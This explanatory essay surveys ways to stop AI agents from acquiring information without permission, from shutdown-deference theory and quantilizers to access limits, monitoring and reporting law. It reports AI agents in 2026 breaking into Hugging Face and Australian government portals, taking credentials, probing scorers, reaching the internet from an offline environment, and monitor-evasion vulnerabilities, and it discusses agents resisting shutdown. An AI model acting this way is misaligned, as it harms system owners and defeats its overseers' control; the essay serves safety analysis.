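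An agent may also stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. Suppose the agent is unsure which of two goals is right. By its estimate, acting now on its best compromise would be worth 50, and letting people switch it off and do the job themselves would be worth 60. But if it could avoid shutdown, study people until it knew which goal was right, and then pursue that goal, the result would be worth 90, so it would prefer to do that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their model, which makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information about its objective.

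Designers might try to prevent this by making the agent believe that human behavior won't reveal the goal. But this would also remove the agent's reason to defer, which is that it thinks people's decisions are informative.

If an agent really has learned what people want, it does little harm by no longer deferring to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the harmful case with an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about their favorite color. This AI would keep collecting information about people without ever reconsidering the paperclips.

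Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an ordinary programming error can have this effect. In his example, there is a 10 percent chance that the agent's reward function has a plus sign instead of a minus sign. An agent with the error ignores an instruction to shut down, because shutdown doesn't look better under any of the possibilities it considers. In half of those cases this causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the most anyone can gain in the game is 2, people would do better not to run the agent. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small, simple and separately checked, so that it works even if the agent's values are wrong.

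Keeping the agent ignorant doesn't reliably help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found cases in which the AI deferred less to the person when it had less information or the person had more. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) adds that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may block some of what the person sees, for instance to communicate something only the assistant knows.

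### Objectives with limits

Some proposals keep a fixed goal but limit how far the agent pursues it. An agent that satisfices, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any result that is good enough. If it had to make 32 paperclips, it could stop checking once it was 99 percent sure of the count. An agent asked to estimate drug spending to within 5 percent would stop searching once its estimate was that accurate. Satisficing would have removed the reason to search a manager's mailbox for material that would slightly improve an adequate email.

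A goal that only requires a good-enough answer doesn't tell the agent which of the good-enough options to choose. If the answer must be within 5 percent, the agent can meet that goal by stealing a table or by finding a published one. Such a goal also doesn't remove the motive to steal when every permitted option falls short.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful version called a quantilizer. The agent starts with the actions a trusted source, such as a conscientious researcher, might take and how likely the source is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the top tenth. With that cutoff, no action can be more than ten times as likely as it was for the researcher. If the researcher would use a stolen key once in 10,000 decisions, the agent would do so at most once in 1,000.

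That guarantee weakens over a long task. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a theft, an agent that makes 1,000 independent decisions has a 63 percent chance of stealing at least once. If only theft works, designers who want results will also be tempted to narrow the range of actions the agent picks from. An agent that picks from the top ten-thousandth of the researcher's actions could steal every time.

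Turner introduced a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. Its score is roughly

R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where R(a) is the task reward for action a, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could then do at some other goal i. The penalty compares each Qᵢ with what it would be if the agent did nothing, and λ sets how much this counts. The method induced cautious behavior even when the other goals were random, so designers don't have to list every wrong. It also worked in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world of cells, without reducing performance on the task.

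Turner's tests were about side effects, but the idea can also apply to information. In this hypothetical example, λ is 2 and each way of finding the drug-spending figure earns a task reward of 20.

| Action | Task reward | Average change in other abilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy one table from an unprotected server | 20 | 0.1 | 19.8 |
| Take a key to the whole database | 20 | 12 | −4 |
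| Learn the answer and much else from public manuals | 20 | 12 | −4 |

The penalty deters the agent from taking the key because a key would help with many goals. The theorems on instrumental convergence predict this kind of acquisition. But the penalty barely deters the theft of a single table, and it discourages an agent from learning widely by permitted means, because the method measures how much power the agent gains rather than whether it has permission. Turner also says his work doesn't offer a way to reliably prevent AI agents from seeking power.

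### No credit for results through a forbidden route

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed an objective that depends on how the agent brings about a result. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. Trainers score each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behavior, so the agent gets no credit for results it brings about by changing that part.

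In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The new objective scores every action as though the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing from pushing and takes the long path.

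For the agent researching drug spending, the delicate part could be the set of restricted files it has opened. Trainers would score its work as though it had opened none of them. An answer that used a figure copied from a restricted database would then score no higher than the answer the agent could have given from open sources. The agent would still have good reason to search those open sources well.

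The agent may still exploit a change it didn't set out to cause. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to the world as it finds it, but with credentials it could be a serious weakness. If the delicate part is the stock of keys on a shared message board, agents have no reason to add a key but can still have a reason to use one that is already there. At Hugging Face, it was enough for one agent to post working credentials. Designers could avoid this by treating the opening of restricted records as delicate, but they have to choose the right boundary in advance.

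Removing a motive also doesn't prevent accidents. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system in which people grow more interested in whatever they see. Users' tastes still changed, though less than under ordinary training, and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an agent that sends 200,000 requests to a public website could overload it without having any incentive to do so.

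The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Trainers need a correct causal diagram, and a diagram of the open web would leave out a great deal. They also need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and for tasks of more than one step, experiments can't provide that without further assumptions.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose to avoid the problem by building a system that isn't an agent. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One produces theories to explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighting those theories by probability. Asked what an insurer spent on a class of medicines, it might give a range of 80 to 120 million dollars and the probability that the true figure falls within it. It has no reason to look for a more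 precise answer, because it has no goal that such an answer would serve.

Scientists run experiments when existing data doesn't settle a question, and a system that only explains existing data would be stuck on the same questions. People could choose the experiments, and the system could help by estimating how much each one would reduce its uncertainty. This is the same expected information gain that a knowledge-seeking agent maximizes. A closed database of patient records may well rank first, and a person would have to reject it because the estimate doesn't factor in whether access is permitted.

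This division of labor is safe only as long as people keep doing their part. A question about drug spending might take a thousand small searches, and few people would want to approve each one. If a company connects the predictor to a program that automatically runs the most informative search, the combined system seeks information as an agent does. In their review of AI safety research, Everitt and colleagues report similar concerns about earlier proposals for AI tools without goals, namely that a system made of specialized tools might acquire the properties of an agent, and that the incentives to give tools more general abilities may be too strong to resist.

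Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using the predictor to check the actions of other agents. It could estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and a program could block the action if the probability was too high. The predictor would not need to gather evidence for itself. But the check would leave the other agent's motive unchanged, so it would have to work every time.

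### Rewarding agents for reporting failure or asking

Companies mostly shape agents by rewarding what they do in training, so they could reward an agent for admitting that it can't complete a task. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing never lowers the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75 percent, an error loses 3 points. A model that is 30 percent sure would then expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing and would score better by admitting that it doesn't know.

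This should reduce made-up answers, such as the invented earnings figures that one of OpenAI's models gave its user. But it could make stolen answers more attractive, because the deduction penalizes wrong guesses and a stolen answer is usually right. Under ordinary scoring, a guess earns the model 0.3 on average and looking at the answer key earns it 1, a gain of 0.7. With the deduction, the model gets 0 for admitting ignorance and 1 for using the key, a gain of 1.

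Giving positive credit for an honest report reduces the value of the key, but it can also make the agent lazy. Suppose an honest report earns r, and an agent has a chance p of finding the answer by permitted means if it makes an effort that subtracts c from its score. It can still report failure if the effort doesn't succeed, so trying is worthwhile only if

p × (1 − r) > c.

With an even chance of success and no credit for reporting failure, the agent will accept an effort of up to 0.5. If reporting failure earns 0.9, it will accept only 0.05. Trainers could reduce this loss of effort by including exercises they know to be impossible and giving the high credit for reporting failure only on those. They would have to identify the impossible exercises correctly, which is difficult when they produce exercises in large numbers.

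An agent can also report afterward what it did. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the account only for honesty, and its admissions did not affect the reward for the original answer. The model often confessed to misbehavior that its answer had concealed, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The method does not remove the motive for taking data, but it removes some of the reason to hide it afterward.

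Rewarding questions is harder, because a question looks worse than an answer to a rater who sees only the agent's next message. In 2024, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi instead judged each response by what happened after a simulated user replied. Models trained this way learned to ask when a request had several meanings, and their answers fit the intended meanings somewhat better. The same approach could reward an agent for asking whether a source is within its scope. But many agents work for hours with nobody available to answer, so they also need to learn to stop when they get no reply.

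Clear instructions can restrain an agent without removing its motive, as OpenAI's product instructions may have done in the company's preliminary tests. If a training method removed the motive, the agent should rarely overstep, even when given only a brief prompt and a task it can't complete honestly.

### Appropriate flows of information

An agent that is willing to stop still has to recognize when it should. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in 2004, offers a more precise standard than whether data is secret. In her theory, information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. She describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. A patient's prescription may properly go from a doctor to a pharmacist in confidence. If an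 agent copies the same prescription to answer a question about spending, the recipient and the terms change, and the flow is improper.

This also explains why copying a file can be wrong even when its owner still has it. It separates the cases of 2026 reasonably well. Anyone may have published school statistics, although an agent's way of collecting them may still be a problem. An AI company's research agent could not properly obtain the personal data in Indian business records, however carelessly the businesses had stored their credentials.

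Guangchen Lan and colleagues trained language models on this idea in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They created about 700 artificial examples in which an assistant had a task and a mix of information it should and should not share. The models had to reason about what was appropriate before responding, and they earned reward for including the necessary details and leaving out the rest. After training, the models made substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures and still did the tasks about as well. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, an existing test of whether AI assistants leak private information when acting for a user.

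The training covered only what an assistant reveals from information it already holds, so a model that would never forward a patient's record might still open one. The theory also applies to acquiring information, so trainers could create similar examples in which an agent decides which files to open. They would need to include cases where the answer is in a file the agent should not open, since an agent gives up nothing by leaving a useless file closed.

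Such an agent would still have to know whether a file is private before deciding whether to read it. An unpublished spreadsheet on an open server may look like a public one, and the agent might discover that it contains patient records only by opening it. Training could teach the agent to check a file's name and location first, and to close the file and report the mistake if it turns out to be private. Owners can help by posting a notice on the server, like the one that sometimes led Claude Code to stop, so that the agent learns the terms before it opens anything.

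## Limits on access and compute, and outside oversight

Training can teach an agent to close a file that turns out to be private, but nobody can yet be sure it always will. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI consiglia di rallentare lo sviluppo dei modelli AI*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that no AI company has solved alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) well enough to keep developing models at full speed. If he is right, developers have reason to add capability limits, which restrict what an agent can reach or do regardless of its goals, and to have somebody check what it did. Financial Express similarly concludes from incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that developers can't rely on instructions alone.

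### Giving an agent less to work with

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposes "stunting" an AI, which means limiting its intellectual abilities or the information it receives. Its developers might run it on slow hardware, give it little memory, or keep data from it. These limits would leave little information or compute available to an agent that has reason to seek both.

Bostrom doubts that developers could stunt a system by the right amount. If they stunted it too little, it might find a way to make itself more intelligent, and if they stunted it too much, it would be just another piece of dumb software. He also warns that a very capable system could infer a great deal from very little data. Even with no data about the world, it might learn about its designers from choices in its source code, and about their technology from the physical characteristics of its circuits.

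Much weaker systems can also work out what someone has withheld, so denying an agent access to a file doesn't always keep the information from it. Suppose a statistics office doesn't publish spending on one class of medicines, because so few patients take them that the figure could identify somebody. If it publishes a total of $500 million, and the other classes add up to $499 million, anybody can find the missing figure by subtraction. Statistics offices often withhold a second figure to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.6 made a harder inference when it worked out which test it was taking, although nobody had told it that it was being tested.

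Summarizing Bostrom's argument on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the philosopher John Danaher stresses that developers would have to impose such limits before a system became superintelligent, because afterward it might be impossible to constrain. In a 2014 paper, Omohundro addressed the same concern with a plan to start with systems that provably run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, and shut down under specified conditions. People would use these systems to help design less limited ones, much as builders use a wooden frame to support a stone arch until it can stand by itself.

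A proof of this kind covers only the aspects of the machine that its authors described. Each system would also have to be capable enough to help build the next one but not capable enough to escape. The range between those two levels may be narrow, because a model that is good at research on secure software is probably also good at finding flaws in such software.

### What each limit denies the agent

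Companies and governments today discuss more modest limits. According to NDTV, an October advisory from India's CERT-In recommends that AI developers block network connections by default during tests and use synthetic credentials instead of real ones. The table lists these and other common limits.

| Limit | What the agent loses | What it may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the data and credentials the task needs | Access to unrelated records | Use keys that other people have left exposed |
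| Outbound connections refused by default | Every site that nobody has approved | Misuse an approved site or service |
| Invented targets in tests | A reason to touch real systems | Leave the test, or take a real system for an invented one |
| Quotas on compute, time and requests | Long searches after the honest routes run out | Combine its quota with those of other agents |
| No access to the scorer | The answer key and the means to change its grade | Guess the scorer's rule or read about it elsewhere |

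An agent drafting a follow-up email needs one contact record. If it can open only that record, it can't search the manager's mailbox, however useful that might be. CERT-In also advises companies to give each run of an agent a limited, short-lived identity. If the agent exposes a key that expires after an hour, a stranger has at most an hour to use it.

Blocking connections by default is only as secure as the exceptions allowed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had other agents look for weaknesses, and they found vulnerabilities "in almost every one" of the services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Even if services were much safer, the combined risk could be high. If each of ten services had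 an independent 5 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one did would be about 40 percent.

Invented targets let a tester measure an agent's ability without putting a real company at risk. A fake key that belongs to no real account can also reveal when an agent strays, because nobody has an innocent reason to use it. But an agent trained only on invented companies may assume that the next company is invented too. Eurasia Review reports that CERT-In also advises stopping an agent automatically when it touches an unapproved third-party system.

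Quotas are useful because an agent that has worked on a task for a very long time is probably stuck. OpenAI found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had mostly used an extremely large amount of reasoning. Suppose 22 of 100 tasks are impossible and agents honestly solve 95 percent of the others within ten hours. About 26 tasks then remain unsolved, of which 22 (85 percent) are impossible. A ten-hour limit would lose about four honest solutions and stop agents on the 22 tasks they could pass only by cheating. The limit has to apply to agents jointly, though, because 1,200 agents with ten hours each have 12,000 hours between them if they can share their findings.

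Limiting access to the scorer requires distinguishing its answer key from its scoring rule. Hiding the key is straightforward in principle, but an agent that doesn't know the rule may go to great lengths to learn it. The agents at Hugging Face wanted to know how the scorer worked because they wrongly believed it would reject the answers they already had. If OpenAI had told them the actual rule, many would probably have cheated on the test by submitting those answers, but they would have had much less reason to break into another company. Publishing the rule is therefore safe only if an agent can't satisfy it by cheating.

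### The Medicare task

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to use published statistics. It gained non-public access to the Medicare statistics portal, ran commands there, took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files.

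Limiting the credentials OpenAI gave the agent would have made little difference, since nothing in the published account suggests that the agent misused them. Limiting the portal's own access might have helped more. If the public statistics service had been able to read only published tables, it would have had no credentials that could be taken.

Refusing connections by default might not have been enough either, because a person listing suitable sites for a question about Medicare spending would probably have approved the Medicare statistics portal. A connection that could only fetch published pages would have been more likely to stop the agent.

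A limit on refused requests might also have kept the agent from reaching the files. Prime Minister Albanese said that blocks had repeatedly stopped the agent, and OpenAI could have ended the run after, say, five refusals and asked a person to review it. Such a limit would also have interrupted some well-behaved agents, because websites refuse automated visitors for many ordinary reasons. Hiding the scorer would probably not have helped, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agent was looking for the scorer.

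Keeping the agent off the live portal would have been the most reliable measure. OpenAI could have given it a saved copy of public pages, or a mock portal for an invented country with invented spending figures. The task was part of training and evaluation, so nobody at OpenAI needed to know what Victoria spent on skin medicines. A mock portal would not help a customer who asks the same question, because the customer needs the real figure.

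### What limits cost

OpenAI has since chosen to use a saved copy of the web for training its frontier models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web material that agents can search without contacting live sites. OpenAI says training and most evaluation don't require live access.

A stored copy will always lack some pages, and this matters most for questions that combine several facts. Suppose the copy has a 90 percent chance of containing any given figure. The question about school counselors in four southern states needed eight figures, and if the gaps are independent, the copy would contain all eight only 43 percent of the time. Recent figures are the most likely to be missing, and researchers often want those.

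Limits on access can also strengthen an agent's motive to take data without permission, because the agent gains more from taking a table when it has no permitted way to get it. Developers could reduce this effect by letting the agent request a missing page or wider access, and by telling it how to report that it never got them. Handling these requests would take people's time, but far less than approving every search.

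OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that security work came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the monitored inference compute (the compute used to run a model).

### Monitoring

Monitoring is meant to catch what the limits fail to prevent. OpenAI's system scans a model's internal activity for signs of trouble and passes possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute to examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to have an alert sent within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

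The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents in that incident took about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. An agent could copy a table in a single action, so monitoring is better at stopping a long attack already under way than at preventing a quick theft.

Monitoring also has to be running to be useful. OpenAI had not applied its monitors of agents' written reasoning to the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch a different one.

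Agents may also be able to avoid monitoring. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the testers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

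### The pauses of 2026

When limits and monitoring prove inadequate, a developer can stop running its agents until it has improved these safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during security tests, announced on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

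OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached an outside chatbot. This time it stopped training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. It resumed training and internal use on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI kept blocking internet access during training after the pause ended, and plans to do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be. OpenAI's testing of the new environment found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. The company did not claim that escape was impossible, and a more difficult route could still exist.

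In each case, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. That allowed it to act quickly, and it knows more about its systems than any outsider does. But it also loses money and time every day it pauses, and no outsider had to agree that the repairs were good enough.

### Independent investigation

In late July, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. The investigators would determine which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the root cause, such as training runs that rewarded the behavior, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address it.

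METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for behavior similar to what they are investigating. Retraining a model without certain data would also help show whether the behavior disappears. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this, because OpenAI set its scope and left out the role of training. The obvious objection is that a company under investigation shouldn't choose which questions the investigators may answer. Examining the role of training would also have been the best way to find out whether the same thing could happen again.

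In OpenAI's defense, it admitted outsiders voluntarily, and the investigation still produced detailed, unflattering findings. An outsider with full access to a dangerous model is also a security risk. U.S. air-crash investigations offer a way to reconcile these concerns. The aircraft's manufacturer contributes its expertise, but a federal board leads the investigation and can compel people to hand over evidence. Giving an AI investigator similar powers would require legislation, whereas METR's proposal depends on developers' consent.

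### Telling the people affected

An investigation is little help to a system owner who doesn't know anything has happened. According to the October advisory on CERT-In's *Advisories* page, none of the affected Indian organizations had detected the access, and it came to light only because AI companies reviewed their own records and reported what they found. Better security might have helped some of the organizations, and CERT-In tells them to replace exposed credentials, restrict what each account can do, and keep logs for at least 180 days.

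OpenAI informed some owners of affected systems much faster than others. On July 20, it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and by the next day it had notified the company and publicly disclosed its involvement. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the authorities without knowing who was responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, identifies those authorities as the local police, while The Decoder identifies them as the FBI.

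Australia waited much longer to hear from OpenAI, which found the June activity in mid-August but did not tell the authorities until September 10, when it wrote to an email address meant for the general public. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, according to Diário de Notícias' *OpenAI admite falha após IA aceder a plataformas do Governo australiano*. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it should have handled its response better. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that the company also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to answer questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

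A developer can avoid most of the harm of a late report by sending a short warning at once and the details later. The agent had taken credentials from the Medicare portal, and the owner could not replace them without knowing they had been taken. By September 10, 72 to 101 days had passed since the access in June, so an owner that kept its logs for 60 days would have had no record of it left to examine. Waiting for a complete account has some merit, since an early report may be wrong and cause needless alarm.

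Eurasia Review proposes that such notices state at least which system the agent reached and roughly when, what kinds of data were involved, how the agent got in, what the developer did to stop it, and what evidence the developer kept. The notices should also separate established facts from guesses. They would go to the owner in confidence, because publishing every incident could help attackers and discourage developers from reporting.

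At present, the developer largely decides when to notify affected organizations. OpenAI says it does so when its models may have bypassed security controls or impaired an online service, or when their misbehavior otherwise harmed a third party, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. It generally withholds the organizations' names when needed to protect them. Withholding names is reasonable for the victims' sake, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has notified everyone it should have.

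### Does the law reach the developer?

Most laws against unauthorized access are written for people who gain access deliberately. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person knew the access was unauthorized. An AI agent is not a person under either law, and its developer may have intended only for it to answer a question about medicines, for example.

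The developer did intend its agent to visit the site, as a prosecutor could point out, but this doesn't establish that anyone at the company intended or knew of the unauthorized part. The case would be stronger if managers knew that their agents often broke in and kept running them on the same tasks. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, before the Medicare case, although the people who later handled the July security incident did not understand its significance. Even so, knowing that agents sometimes gain forbidden access is not the same as knowing that one will enter a particular system.

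Australian criminal law's basic offense of unauthorized access also covers only data that an access control system protects, so the dispute over whether the Medicare portal required a login could matter in court. This requirement is just as hard to apply to two other Australian sites. The New South Wales crime-mapping tool supplies credentials to its visitors' browsers, and OpenAI's model used that tool to reach configuration details and logs. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed key, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible.

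Civil law may cover more cases than criminal law because the owner doesn't always have to prove a guilty mind. Under section 43 of India's Information Technology Act, a person who accesses a computer without its owner's permission may have to pay compensation. The separate criminal provision requires dishonesty or fraud. An Indian company would still have to persuade a court that the AI agent's developer was the "person" who gained access.

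American courts have held companies responsible for their software. In 2000, a federal court ordered the auction-search company Bidder's Edge to stop sending an automated program to eBay's site, where it was making about 100,000 requests a day. But Bidder's Edge had sent the program there deliberately and continued after eBay objected, so the case is a better precedent against a developer that ignores a complaint than against one whose agent acts unexpectedly. California's highest court later ruled that a claim like eBay's requires damage to the computer or interference with its use, and an agent that copied one table would probably cause neither.

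An owner could also sue for negligence, which fits a stray agent better than hacking law does because it depends on whether the developer took reasonable care rather than on what the developer intended. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to use an exposed key, and a court could compare the developer's precautions with the limits described above. The owner would still have to prove a loss that the law recognizes, which is difficult when the agent read some files and left them intact.

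### Duties to report

Several reporting duties are in force as of December 2026, but none was designed for an owner whose data somebody else's agent has read.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's cybersecurity rules | The affected organization | CERT-In | Six hours after noticing the incident |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The organization responsible for the personal data | A data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach |
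| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay after learning of a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The Indian six-hour deadline and the European 72-hour deadline start when the affected organization learns of the incident. If it doesn't notice the incident itself, neither deadline starts until somebody else tells it.

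The other two rules apply to developers, but they mainly cover more serious events. California's definition of a critical safety incident centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare case probably would not qualify. The European definition is broader and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it might cover an agent that reads personal data. However, it may not cover an experimental model that a company uses only internally. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers on January 1, 2027.

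None of these rules clearly requires a developer to tell a system's owner that the developer's agent has accessed the system. In Australia, critics are calling for mandatory breach notification and heavier fines, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*. A notification deadline would help in cases like those in India only if it started when the developer discovered the access.
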